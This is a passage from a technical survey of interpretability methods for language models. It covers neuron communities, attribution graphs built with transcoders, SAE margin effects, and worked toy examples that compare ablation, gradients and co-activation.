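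The results are also sensitive to γ. The best single value, 256, covered 5.74% of the prompts, and the best pair, 128 and 512, covered 8.13%. The six values together covered 10.28%, so relying on one would lose almost half of the coverage. Adding eight more values raised the total only to 10.37%. Shilov and colleagues found that the communities also depend on the choice of prompts.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

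One community helps the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues studied six of its neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. The full community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in the article "an".

That figure shows that the community is specific to "an", but not that it matters whenever "an" occurs. To test this, they used 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed the tests on them. Removing the six neurons caused a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons barely changed most predictions. Keeping only the six neurons and four others that are always on, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

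Removing nearly all the neurons in the six layers caused a median divergence of 3.15, less than removing the community's six neurons alone. Some of the other neurons in these layers probably counteract the community, so removing them too partly offsets the effect of its removal. The model's prediction hardly depended on the community for a few prompts, such as "to give you an", where the phrase itself makes "example" likely.

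Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the community had passed. They set the other neurons in the six layers to zero, except for the always-on ones. The table shows the mean divergence from the original prediction for some of the subsets.

| Neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
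| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the effect on its own, yet removing it from the full set changes almost nothing. A researcher who removed the neurons one at a time here would have concluded that none of them mattered. The community gives researchers a candidate set of neurons to remove together.

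Shilov and colleagues call the pattern "redundant voting". No neuron has to change its activity when another is missing. Suppose the log odds of a vowel-initial word are −4 without the six neurons, and each neuron adds 2.

| Neurons removed | Log odds | Probability of a vowel-initial word | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 99.97% | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 99.8% | 0.001 |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
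| 6 | −4 | 2% | 4.0 |

Every neuron contributes equally here, but removing the first one has almost no visible effect because the remaining votes are still more than enough. A logit difference would fall by 2 with each removal. Repeating the 64 tests with that measure would show whether the real neurons add their votes or compensate for one another.

Some communities lack redundancy. In a group of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

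### Comparing the sources of edges

Shilov and colleagues also tested how much the communities depend on the score that selects the neurons. In a separate experiment with one million prompts, they built graphs from eight scores and, for each score, linked neurons that ranked in the top five of their layers on the same prompts. They applied the same causal tests to all the resulting communities, on the same 852,263 prompts. The table gives the share of prompts explained by up to 10,000 communities.

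| Score used to select neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activity × gradient for the top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activity × gradient for the top prediction | 9.04% |
| Activity × gradient for the word that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activity × gradient for the gap between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient for the top prediction alone | 6.31% |
| Activity × length of the neuron's output vector | 2.74% |
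| Activity | 2.72% |
| Standardised activity | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

The first score is the attribution used in the main experiment, so it produces a graph of co-attribution. The three scores without a gradient produce graphs of co-activation, and their communities explained less than a third as many prompts as those from the first score. Standardising the activity, so that neurons with generally high values don't dominate, didn't improve the results. The gradient alone did more than twice as well as activity alone, but combining the two was clearly best.

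For the last row, Shilov and colleagues took the co-attribution communities that had explained at least one prompt and randomly swapped their members within each layer. A community with neurons in layers 3 and 7, for example, keeps the same number in each layer, but they now come from other communities. The shuffled groups therefore contain the same influential neurons in the wrong combinations. Their coverage of 2.91% probably comes from cases where a single influential neuron is enough to pass the tests in one layer. The rise from 2.91% to 9.94% is good evidence that the grouping itself is informative, beyond the choice of neurons.

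The three co-activation scores fell slightly below those of the shuffled communities, but this does not show that co-activation is worse than chance. The shuffled communities had an advantage because attribution had already selected their neurons for influence, whereas the co-activation graphs were built from activity alone. A fair test of whether co-activation groups neurons sensibly would shuffle the co-activation communities in the same way.

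The comparison also changes two things at once, because each score determines both the neurons in the graph and the edges between them. Co-activation might work much better for linking neurons already selected by attribution. The results do show that high activity is a poor criterion for selecting neurons, at least at the last token in this model.

They may not carry over to SAE features. Most features are zero on most tokens, so knowing that a feature is active is more informative than knowing that a neuron is. Deng and colleagues did find useful groups of co-active features, though they used ablation to choose among them.

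### Communities of other components

Communities of features that activate together often look meaningful. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* applies the Leiden algorithm to transcoder features in two small Gemma 3 models and finds communities with interpretable subjects. Finding an interpretable community doesn't establish that it affects the model's output.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, tested communities of modules by fine-tuning them. They linked modules of Llama 2 models that matter for the same skills and grouped them with the Louvain algorithm. Fine-tuning only the community associated with a skill changed the weights more than fine-tuning a random set of modules of the same size, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Fine-tuning all the modules worked best. The communities may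 still contribute to those skills in the original model, since fine-tuning tests where a model can learn, not the effect of ablating its modules.

The best evidence for grouping by co-activation comes from attention heads. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, recorded how strongly each head focused on a single token, and grouped heads whose focus rose and fell on the same prompts into communities. Xu then zeroed one community at a time and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of the same size. In two models, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, zeroing the communities did more damage than zeroing the random sets, on both ordinary text and artificial repeated sequences.

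The clearest result came from ten heads in the first two layers of OLMo 1B. Removing them lowered accuracy on ordinary text from 27.8% to 10.4% and raised the prediction loss by 1.44 nats, whereas removing random heads slightly lowered the loss. However, the random heads could come from any layer. Heads in the first two layers may matter more than others, so random sets from those layers would have been a better control. The evidence was weaker on the repeated sequences, where Xu matched the layers. Removing the OLMo community raised the loss by 1.85 nats, compared with an average of 0.60 (standard deviation 0.69) for the controls.

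In addition to co-activation, Xu used labels from an earlier study, such as "attends to the previous token", to help decide how many communities to form and which one to test.

Results for Pythia on ordinary text depend on how behaviour is measured. Removing nine heads lowered the logit of the right token by 3.00 but raised the loss by only 0.05. Xu suggests that later layers repaired much of the damage and recommends the logit as the main measure. But the loss is the logarithm of the softmax total minus the right token's logit, so the logarithm of the total fell by about 2.95. Most of the drop was therefore shared by the other tokens' logits and had no effect on the probabilities. The fall in accuracy, from 27.9% to 21.1%, is better evidence that the heads matter.

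The method failed on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only some of the MLP blocks. On ordinary text, the co-activation graph had no communities that matched the labels. Xu then grouped the prompts by which blocks they used and built a separate graph for each group. One of these graphs matched the labels better than any of ten random groupings did, so its structure was unlikely to be noise. Yet removing one of its communities, a set of 22 heads, lowered the model's loss by 0.65 nats on the prompts where Xu had found it and by 1.25 on the others. Removing random sets lowered the loss by only 0.08 and 0.20. The 22 heads were active together and had a large effect, but on average they made the model's predictions worse.

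## Reading influence from an attribution graph

Two neurons or features in the same community tend to matter on the same prompts, but this doesn't show whether one acts on the other. In an attribution graph, each edge estimates how much one feature changes another on a single prompt, so it has a direction and a sign. These estimates predict fairly well how ablating one feature changes others. But they describe a simplified version of the model, which can leave out the step a researcher wants to explain.

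### What an edge measures

Let a_s be the activity of a source feature s, and let h_t be the encoder's score for a later feature t, before the activation function decides whether t is active. The edge from s to t is

A(s → t) = a_s × ∂h_t/∂a_s

If s has activity 4 and each unit of activity raises the score of t by 0.5, the edge from s to t is 2. An edge is the same kind of estimate as a feature's attribution, but it uses another feature's score instead of the behaviour measure.

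Edges based on decoder similarity or co-activation have no direction. A co-activation edge may only reflect a cause that both features share, whereas an attribution edge is zero if neither feature contributes to the other.

Part of the derivative, called the virtual weight, doesn't depend on the prompt. It is the dot product e_t·d_s of the target's encoder direction and the source's decoder direction. One could compute virtual weights for every pair of features in a model, but they are hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined them in an 18-layer research model at Anthropic. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant share connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens, so those connections probably never matter.

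They therefore multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of co-activation:

corrected weight = (e_t·d_s) × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

Correcting the weights for co-activation removed many unrelated connections for a feature that promotes the names of games. Co-activation is useful here for filtering connections that the weights already suggest. But the filter hides inhibition, because if one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together and the corrected weight is zero.

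### Building the graph for one prompt

A derivative through an MLP block may be accurate only for small changes. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing all the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder feature takes input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

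The replacement is imperfect. In the 18-layer model it chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which the researchers had limited to predictions that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. For each prompt they therefore make two corrections:

1. They add the transcoder's reconstruction error back at every layer and token, as a constant.
2. Like RelP, they hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their original values.

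The corrected model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. It is also linear between features, so a feature's score is the sum of its incoming edges. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the most likely output tokens. A feature active at two tokens counts as two nodes.

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Texas" feature has incoming edges of +6 from a "Dallas" feature, +3 from a "state" feature and −1 from an error node. Its score is the sum of these edges, 8.

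Attribution graphs can also use other units. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses a separate transcoder for each layer, and computes edges for only the 7,500 most influential features because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory. With ordinary SAEs, the derivative has to pass through the MLP block, so an edge is only a local slope.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide each node's incoming edges by their total. The shares for the "Texas" feature are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The strength of a path is the product of its shares, so if "Texas" supplies half of the input to the answer "Austin", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" has a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. With the shares in a matrix N, the influence of every node on every other, summed over all paths,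 is

B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence left in the graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

Completeness here means the share of the important nodes' input that comes from tokens and features still in the graph. It differs from the completeness of a set of ablated units. The table shows how the graph's completeness falls on one prompt that asks for an acronym.

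| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A node that looks central may have no net effect, because the calculation ignores signs. If a feature raises the logit of "Austin" by 3 along one path and lowers it by 3 along another, both paths add to its influence, yet removing the feature would leave the logit unchanged. A thick edge can also lead to a feature that hardly affects the answer, and pruning can discard many weak nodes that together contribute a lot. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore uses large scores to shortlist edges to check by patching or ablation.

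Checking that the pruned graph still gives the right answer is not enough. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) builds graphs from pieces of a model's weights and finds that ordinary pruning can select pieces that give the right answer only when the others are removed in one particular way. Its main method also searches for the most damaging ways to ablate the discarded pieces, and requires the prediction to hold under them.

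### What error nodes and fixed attention hide

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one ends there. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had activated the refusal features.

A graph can lose much of its explanation in this way while its completeness barely changes. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a single fact in a model but kept the old transcoder. On prompts about that fact, completeness fell by a median of only about 0.06, but the replacement score, the share of influence that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens, fell by about 0.3. Neither score changed much on prompts about other facts, so the error nodes had probably absorbed the new computation.

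Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graph doesn't show why the model moved information from one token to another. One of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt and left out how the model identified 1945 as correct. Anthropic has since introduced a way to add attention to these graphs.

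The transcoder may also compute the right output through different steps from the model's. On an analogy between capitals, single-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but it hides any steps in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose computation is known. The transcoder replaced a calculation of several steps with a sum of one-step calculations, which the usual penalty on active features favoured.

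### What interventions have confirmed

Ameisen and colleagues test a graph by changing features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output respond as the edges predict. They usually change groups of features that have the same role on the prompt, such as three that respond to "digital" in different contexts. They formed these groups by hand. Clustering by decoder directions or by the graph's own edges did not produce all the groups they needed.

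For "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98. This fits the graph, since the first digit stayed the same and 9 + 9 ends in 8. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 changed the answer to 91. By the same reasoning, it should have been 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2.

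The researchers reversed the sign of each feature's activity because setting it to zero often changed the output too little. One feature in the acronym example had a clear effect only when its activity was set to −5 times the original value. Because these edits were so large, the tests are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

They also ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect measured by ablation. Influence over all paths predicted effects on the output better than the direct edge to the output did, and both predicted them better than the feature's activity.

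The correlation of 0.72 partly reflects how the test works. A direct edge is almost certain to pass because the ablations hold attention fixed, as the graph does, and apply the same linear weights that define the edge. The test is only informative about indirect effects, in which one feature changes a second and the second changes a third. In a separate comparison, the original and replacement models responded similarly one layer after an edit, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but their responses diverged over later layers, so a long path is weaker evidence than a short one.

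A feature's edges can still provide information that its description lacks. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents preliminary experiments in which a feature's downstream connections help predict whether it will steer the model. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes of this work that two features can respond to similar text and promote similar tokens but have different effects. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* largely supports circuit tracing, though it suggests that different kinds of transcoder may split the same mechanism differently.

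### Graphs of neurons

Arora and colleagues also computed edges between the neurons that matter for verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Neurons need no transcoder, so their graphs have no error nodes. They rescale each edge by how much the target matters to the output:

flow(s → t) = [edge from s to t / activity of t] × attribution of t

If s supplies 1 of the 4 units of activity in t, and t has an attribution of 2 logits, the flow is 0.5 logits.

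Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 neurons with the highest attributions, kept the strongest edges, and dropped any neuron left without an incoming or outgoing edge. About 100,000 edges were enough to preserve over 80% of the preference for the right verb. Edges based only on direct effects did better than edges that included effects through intermediate neurons. The test ablates whole neurons rather than individual edges, so it shows that the edges lead to useful neurons but doesn't establish that each connection is real.

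Arora and colleagues then studied 50 questions about state capitals. On the question about Dallas, 257 neurons had high attributions. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". To test a group, they multiplied its neurons' activity by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of another state, as the graph predicts.

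Steering the "state" group never changed the model's top answer, although its neurons had passed the same attribution threshold as those in the other groups. The steering may still have changed the probabilities, or other neurons may carry the same information. By contrast, changing one neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

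### Features just below the cutoff

An attribution graph normally includes only features that are active before the intervention. Karl Li measured the consequences of this in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, using pairs of TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. A TopK SAE keeps the k highest scores as activities and sets the rest to zero. The standard graph predicts how every score changes, but it applies the changes only to features that were already in the top k.

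Suppose that k = 2 and that zeroing a feature in the earlier layer lowers B's score by 0.2 and raises C's by 0.1.

| Feature | Score before | Score after | Activity before | Activity after | Standard graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| C | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |

C was just below the cutoff, so a tiny rise in its score makes its activity jump from 0 to 3, while B drops out. The standard graph predicts neither jump. Li measures the error as

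error = ‖predicted change − true change‖ / ‖true change‖

In this example it is 4.10 / 4.24 = 0.97, hardly better than predicting no change at all, which scores 1.

Such jumps are common. In five public pairs of SAEs, zeroing one feature changed the next layer's selection of features in 74–89% of cases, depending on the pair. In these cases, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in activity. Reducing a feature by only 10% changed the selection in 19–25% of cases.

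Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then selects the top k again. In the example, it predicts every activity correctly. For layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, it cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, and the other four public pairs showed similar gains. On a measure that averages the error differently, a version that kept all the scores but used the old cutoff had an error of 0.516, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph, so most of the gain comes from selecting the top k again.

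The problem depends on the type of SAE. In a ReLU SAE, feature activity rises gradually from zero, and the standard graph's error was only 0.075. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders use JumpReLU, where each feature jumps from zero to its own threshold. They could therefore have the same problem, but Li did not test one.

A researcher who wants only the new activities may not need either graph. On an A100 graphics processor, rerunning the block for 48 interventions at one token took 2.93 milliseconds, whereas building and using the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds. Rerunning was still faster at 768 interventions, the largest number Li timed there. On an Apple M4 processor, the margin graph became faster at 192 interventions.

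The choice of SAE also affects which edges appear. Li trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights and tried to reconstruct one SAE's graph from another's. This recovered 85% of the graph's squared size when the second graph kept every feature, but 47% when it kept only the selected features. Most of the loss came from features just below the selection cutoff. An edge can therefore be missing from a second graph even though the same influence is present.

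### Predicting features and predicting behaviour

Better predictions of feature activity did not give better predictions of the model's answer. Li gave Pythia-70M sentences that required a singular or plural verb, and reduced or removed one feature at a time at the last token. Li measured behaviour as the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. Li tested each graph by writing the feature activities it predicted into the next layer and comparing the resulting change in the logit difference with the change the intervention actually caused. The table gives the mean error over 4,893 interventions with a noticeable effect.

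| Activities written into the model | Error in logits |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact activities after the intervention | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The margin graph did worse than predicting no change. Using the exact activities also did worse, so the graph's prediction errors can't be the main cause. The cause is the reconstruction error, which the test kept at its pre-intervention value.

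In the earlier example, when C replaces B, the SAE's reconstruction loses 3 units of B's decoder direction and gains 3 units of C's. If the two directions are perpendicular, the reconstruction moves by 4.24, even though the scores moved by only 0.1 and 0.2. In the real model, the reconstruction error also changes and cancels most of this movement. On the public pairs, the part of the reconstruction's change due to features entering and leaving was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the whole change in the model's activation. Writing in the new activities while keeping the old error leaves this excess uncancelled. The standard graph avoids the excess because it ignores the jumps that occur when features enter or leave.

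Success at predicting which features will change is therefore not evidence of success at predicting what the model will do, or vice versa. Researchers should repeat the feature selection or rerun the layer to learn which features an intervention switches on, and measure the model's answer to learn how the intervention affects it. Li's output test covers only one task and one pair of SAEs, so the sizes of these errors may differ in other settings.

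The same problem affects paths through several layers. When Li predicted the activities in a middle layer, decoded them and passed the result to a third layer, the error was 0.884 for the standard graph and 0.999 for the margin graph. A single derivative through both blocks, without decoding the features in between, had an error of 0.053. A path of edges through SAE features may predict its endpoint poorly even when a direct estimate is accurate.

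### An unsuccessful replication in GPT-2 small

Graphs can also fail to explain anything even when some of their nodes make sense. David Udell and collaborators tried to explain single predictions of GPT-2 small with the SAE-based method of Samuel Marks and colleagues. They computed each feature's attribution for the loss, kept the highest-scoring features at every layer, and estimated how much each contributed through later features. To avoid double counting when feature A affects C both directly and through B, they excluded the part that passes through B from the direct edge between A and C.

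They first checked the method on "Copyright (C", which GPT-2 completes with a closing parenthesis. The method recovered a chain of features for words beginning with C that they had already found by another method. They then looked at the highest-scoring feature for each of five prompts and the tokens it promoted.

| End of prompt | GPT-2's first choice | What the top feature promotes |
|---|---|---|
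| "Copyright (C" | ")" (82%) | Closing parentheses, forms of "be" |
| "basketball is Michael" | "Jordan" (81%) | Various surnames of people called Michael |
| "Make America Great" | "Again" (95%) | Capitalised transition words |
| "that is the" (from *Hamlet*) | "question" (6%) | "Question" |
| "the Earth says" | "hello" (9%) | Computer code |

By the paper's count, only the features for the parenthesis and for "question" matched the prediction. Tracing the strongest edges into these two features revealed little that explained them. In both cases, two of the three upstream features had no clear meaning, and the third promoted casual exclamations. The exclamation feature and one of the unclear features were the same in both cases.

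Udell concludes that single-layer features can't be combined into a full explanation, and that cross-layer transcoders are probably necessary. The evidence for this is weak. The project covered five prompts and did not run a cross-layer transcoder on them, and Arora and colleagues built a readable graph from neurons, which also belong to single layers. The toy model of unfaithful transcoders suggests that a clearer graph may be less accurate.

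The failure also concerns how well the graph explains the prediction more than whether its features affect it. A feature that promotes several surnames could help produce "Jordan" along with others, and someone looking at only the top feature would miss this. When the team ablated chains of features with a clear meaning, the output changed in sensible ways. Their results are a good reason not to expect the edges of such a graph to give a readable explanation, but they leave open whether its highest-scoring features affect the prediction.

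## What to conclude when the methods disagree

Decoder similarity, co-activation, attribution and ablation can each pick out different features for the same behaviour. Their disagreement is often informative, because a bystander, a redundant pair and an inactive feature each produce a different pattern of results. An invented model with six features shows these patterns clearly, because we can work out every effect by hand.

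### Six features and eight prompts

Suppose that activation vectors have four entries and that the behaviour measure is

y = x₁ + x₃ + min(1, x₄)

The last term rises with x₄ until x₄ reaches 1, and then stays flat. An SAE with six features reconstructs the activation vectors exactly.

| Feature | Decoder direction | Activity on prompts 1–2 | On prompts 3–4 | On prompts 5–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
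| A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0.96, 0.28, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| F | (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |

The activation vector is (1, 1.75, 0, 2) on prompts 1 and 2, (0, 0.75, 1, 2) on prompts 3 and 4, and zero on the rest. So y is 2 on the first four prompts and 0 on the other four.

A and D each add 1 to y when they are active. E and F each add 1 to x₄, but only the first unit of x₄ affects y, so either feature alone has the same effect as both. C changes only x₂, which doesn't affect y. B would raise y if it were active, but it never is.

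### What each method finds

Suppose a researcher already knows about A and wants to find the other features responsible for y. In the table, the ablation row and the two gradient rows give the drop in y, averaged over prompts 1 to 4. The steering row gives the rise in y after adding one unit of the decoder direction on prompts 5 to 8.

| Method | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
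| Cosine similarity with A | 1 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation with A | 1 | none | 1 | −0.33 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Correlation with y | 0.58 | none | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablating the feature alone | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Activity × gradient | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steering | 1 | 0.96 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

A search for decoder directions with a cosine of at least 0.7 to A finds only B. Ablating B has no effect because B is inactive, like the inert matches that Bal found in a toy network. Steering with B works almost as well as steering with A, so a researcher who tested B only by steering would wrongly conclude that B was one of the causes.

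The attribution formula from Dupre la Tour and Mossing would also credit B, because it uses the whole activation vector. On prompts 1 and 2, that vector has a component of 1.45 along B's direction, and the slope of y in that direction is 0.96. With zero as the replacement value, B's attribution is 1.39, more than A's 1.

Decoder similarity is more useful to a researcher who starts from E. The decoder vectors of E and F have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so the researcher would find F, which is redundant with E.

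A search for features whose activity has a correlation above 0.9 with A's finds only C, and ablating C also has no effect. More analysis of the same recordings would not reveal the mistake. On all eight prompts, x₁ equals x₂ − 0.375x₄, so this formula fits the data just as well as the true one:

y = x₂ − 0.375x₄ + x₃ + min(1, x₄)

If it were correct, ablating C would lower y by 1 on prompts 1 and 2, and ablating A would do nothing. Guo and colleagues proved this limit for recorded activity in general. Ablating A and C separately distinguishes the two formulas.

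Ablating A or D lowers y by 1 on the two prompts where the feature is active, which gives the average of 0.5. Ablating E or F alone lowers x₄ from 2 to 1, but min(1, x₄) is still 1. The gradient with respect to x₄ is also zero at x₄ = 2, so attribution agrees with single ablation on all six features. But ablating E and F together lowers y by 1 on each of the first four prompts.

Comparing totals would reveal the problem. Removing all the features together lowers y by 2, but the effects of removing them one at a time add up to only 1.

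Integrated gradients account for the missing half. If all the features rise together from zero to their current activity, x₄ rises from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of that rise and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. E then gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and F gets 1.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. The attributions of A, D, E and F now add up to 2, which matches the total change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that this match depends on averaging the slope at enough points. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) uses the same curve, written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), and the same point, x = 2, to show how plain gradients fail.

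The 0.5 for E is its share of the combined effect of E and F, and does not predict the effect of ablating E alone. Using a separate path for E, with F held at its current activity, would give the correct estimate of 0.

A feature graph gives a third set of candidates. If we draw edges between features whose correlation is above 0.9, the threshold that Deng and colleagues used, the connected components are {A, C} and {E, F}. D has no edges, so their procedure would discard it. The graph includes the redundant pair that single ablation missed, but it also includes a bystander and omits a real cause.

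Lowering the threshold to 0.5 puts all five active features in one component, including C, because A and D each have a correlation of 0.58 with E and F. No threshold gives a component that contains A, D, E and F but not C. Real components may contain bystanders too. Some of the components that Deng and colleagues found for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland, though the descriptions were often unreliable.

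A graph of co-attribution would leave out C, but with plain gradients it would also leave out E and F. The problem may be less severe in real models, since Shilov and colleagues used plain gradients and still found six largely redundant neurons. One likely reason is that the log-probability of a word rarely becomes completely flat. They also kept the five highest-scoring neurons in every layer, however small the scores were.

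### Redundant features and features that act only together

A search by decoder similarity can miss the opposite arrangement, in which two features have an effect only in combination. Suppose features P and Q each have activity 5, and each decoder direction has a cosine of 0.3 with both the encoder and decoder directions of a later feature T. Each then adds 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 to T's score. If T becomes active only when its score exceeds 2, neither P nor Q can activate it alone, but together they give it an activity of 3. A search for decoder directions similar to T's would miss both, even with a cosine threshold of 0.4.

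Droste and colleagues propose that pairs like this one explain many of the strong effects they found between dissimilar features. The deciding test is to measure all four combinations. The table compares E and F, P and Q, and two independent features that each add 1.

| Features kept | E and F: contribution to y | P and Q: activity of T | Independent features: total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 3 | 2 |
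| Only the first | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the second | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Integrated gradients can't replace removing features. Suppose two features, a and b, each have activity 1. If the measure is their product ab, both must be active for it to equal 1. If it is a + b − ab, either is enough. Integrated gradients gives each feature 0.5 in both cases, but removing one feature lowers the measure by 1 in the first case and by 0 in the second.

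Testing all four combinations for every pair takes too many runs when there are hundreds of features. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, propose a way to sort them with fewer runs. They test each connection in the model twice, first by removing it from a normal run and then by restoring it alone in a run on a counterpart prompt.

| Removing it alone | Restoring it alone | Likely arrangement |
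|---|---|---|
| Large effect | Little effect | It acts only together with others. |
| Little effect | Large effect | It is redundant. |
| Large effect | Large effect | It contributes independently. |

Testing each feature by both removing and restoring it takes only twice as many runs as testing by removal alone. In the six-feature example, restoring either E or F by itself on a prompt where no features are active raises y by 1, which shows that the two are redundant.

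Chen and colleagues checked the classification on the name task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing two connections that seemed to act only together did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two independent connections did much more damage than removing one. Removing one redundant connection did little damage, but this is weak evidence because they had identified redundant connections by the small effect of removing them.

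The classification also requires the lists from the two tests to be about equally long. If the removal list is much longer, some connections that can act alone will appear only on that list and look as if they act only with others.

Both tests can fail when the arrangements are nested. Suppose y = a × max(e, f) and all three features have activity 1. Removing e does nothing because f remains, and restoring e alone does nothing because a is missing. A researcher would conclude that e has no role, although it is one of two interchangeable parts. Chen and colleagues assume that no further combination of this kind lies between the connections and the output.

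Removing random subsets of features detects this case. If each feature has an even chance of being present, then a is present and f is absent in a quarter of the runs. In those runs e makes a difference of 1, so its average effect is 0.25. The same method gives E and F an average effect of 0.5 each and C an effect of 0. The researcher doesn't have to guess which features back each other up.

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested random subsets of the 16 SAE features most active on each prompt, for six behaviours in each of three models. For each prompt they ran 384 subsets, used 256 to estimate the features' effects, and predicted the results of the other 128. Predictions that added up single-feature effects ranked those 128 subsets almost correctly, with an average correlation of 0.978. Including an interaction for every pair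 of features raised the correlation in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, to an average of 0.996.

Interactions among these features were usually small. They mattered more when the researchers combined steering directions on MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult multiple-choice questions, where including pairs raised the correlation from 0.587 to 0.779. The main experiments edited only one layer and one token at a time, so they provide little evidence about backups elsewhere in the model.

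### Features that act at another token

The six-feature example has only one token per prompt. In a longer prompt, a feature can act from a token the researcher isn't looking at. Suppose feature G has activity 2 on the word "France", and an attention head carries half of this to the last token, where it adds 1 to y. G is inactive at the last token. A probe that reads only that token predicts no effect, and ablating G there does nothing, but ablating it on "France" lowers y by 1. Guo and colleagues often found this mismatch between probes and attribution.

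Co-activation can also miss a connection between two features that are active on different tokens. Suppose there are eight prompts of ten tokens each, and four of them show the behaviour. Feature G is active only on one earlier token in each of those four prompts, and feature H only on the last token of each. The correlation between G and H is then −0.05 when computed across tokens but 1 when computed across prompts.

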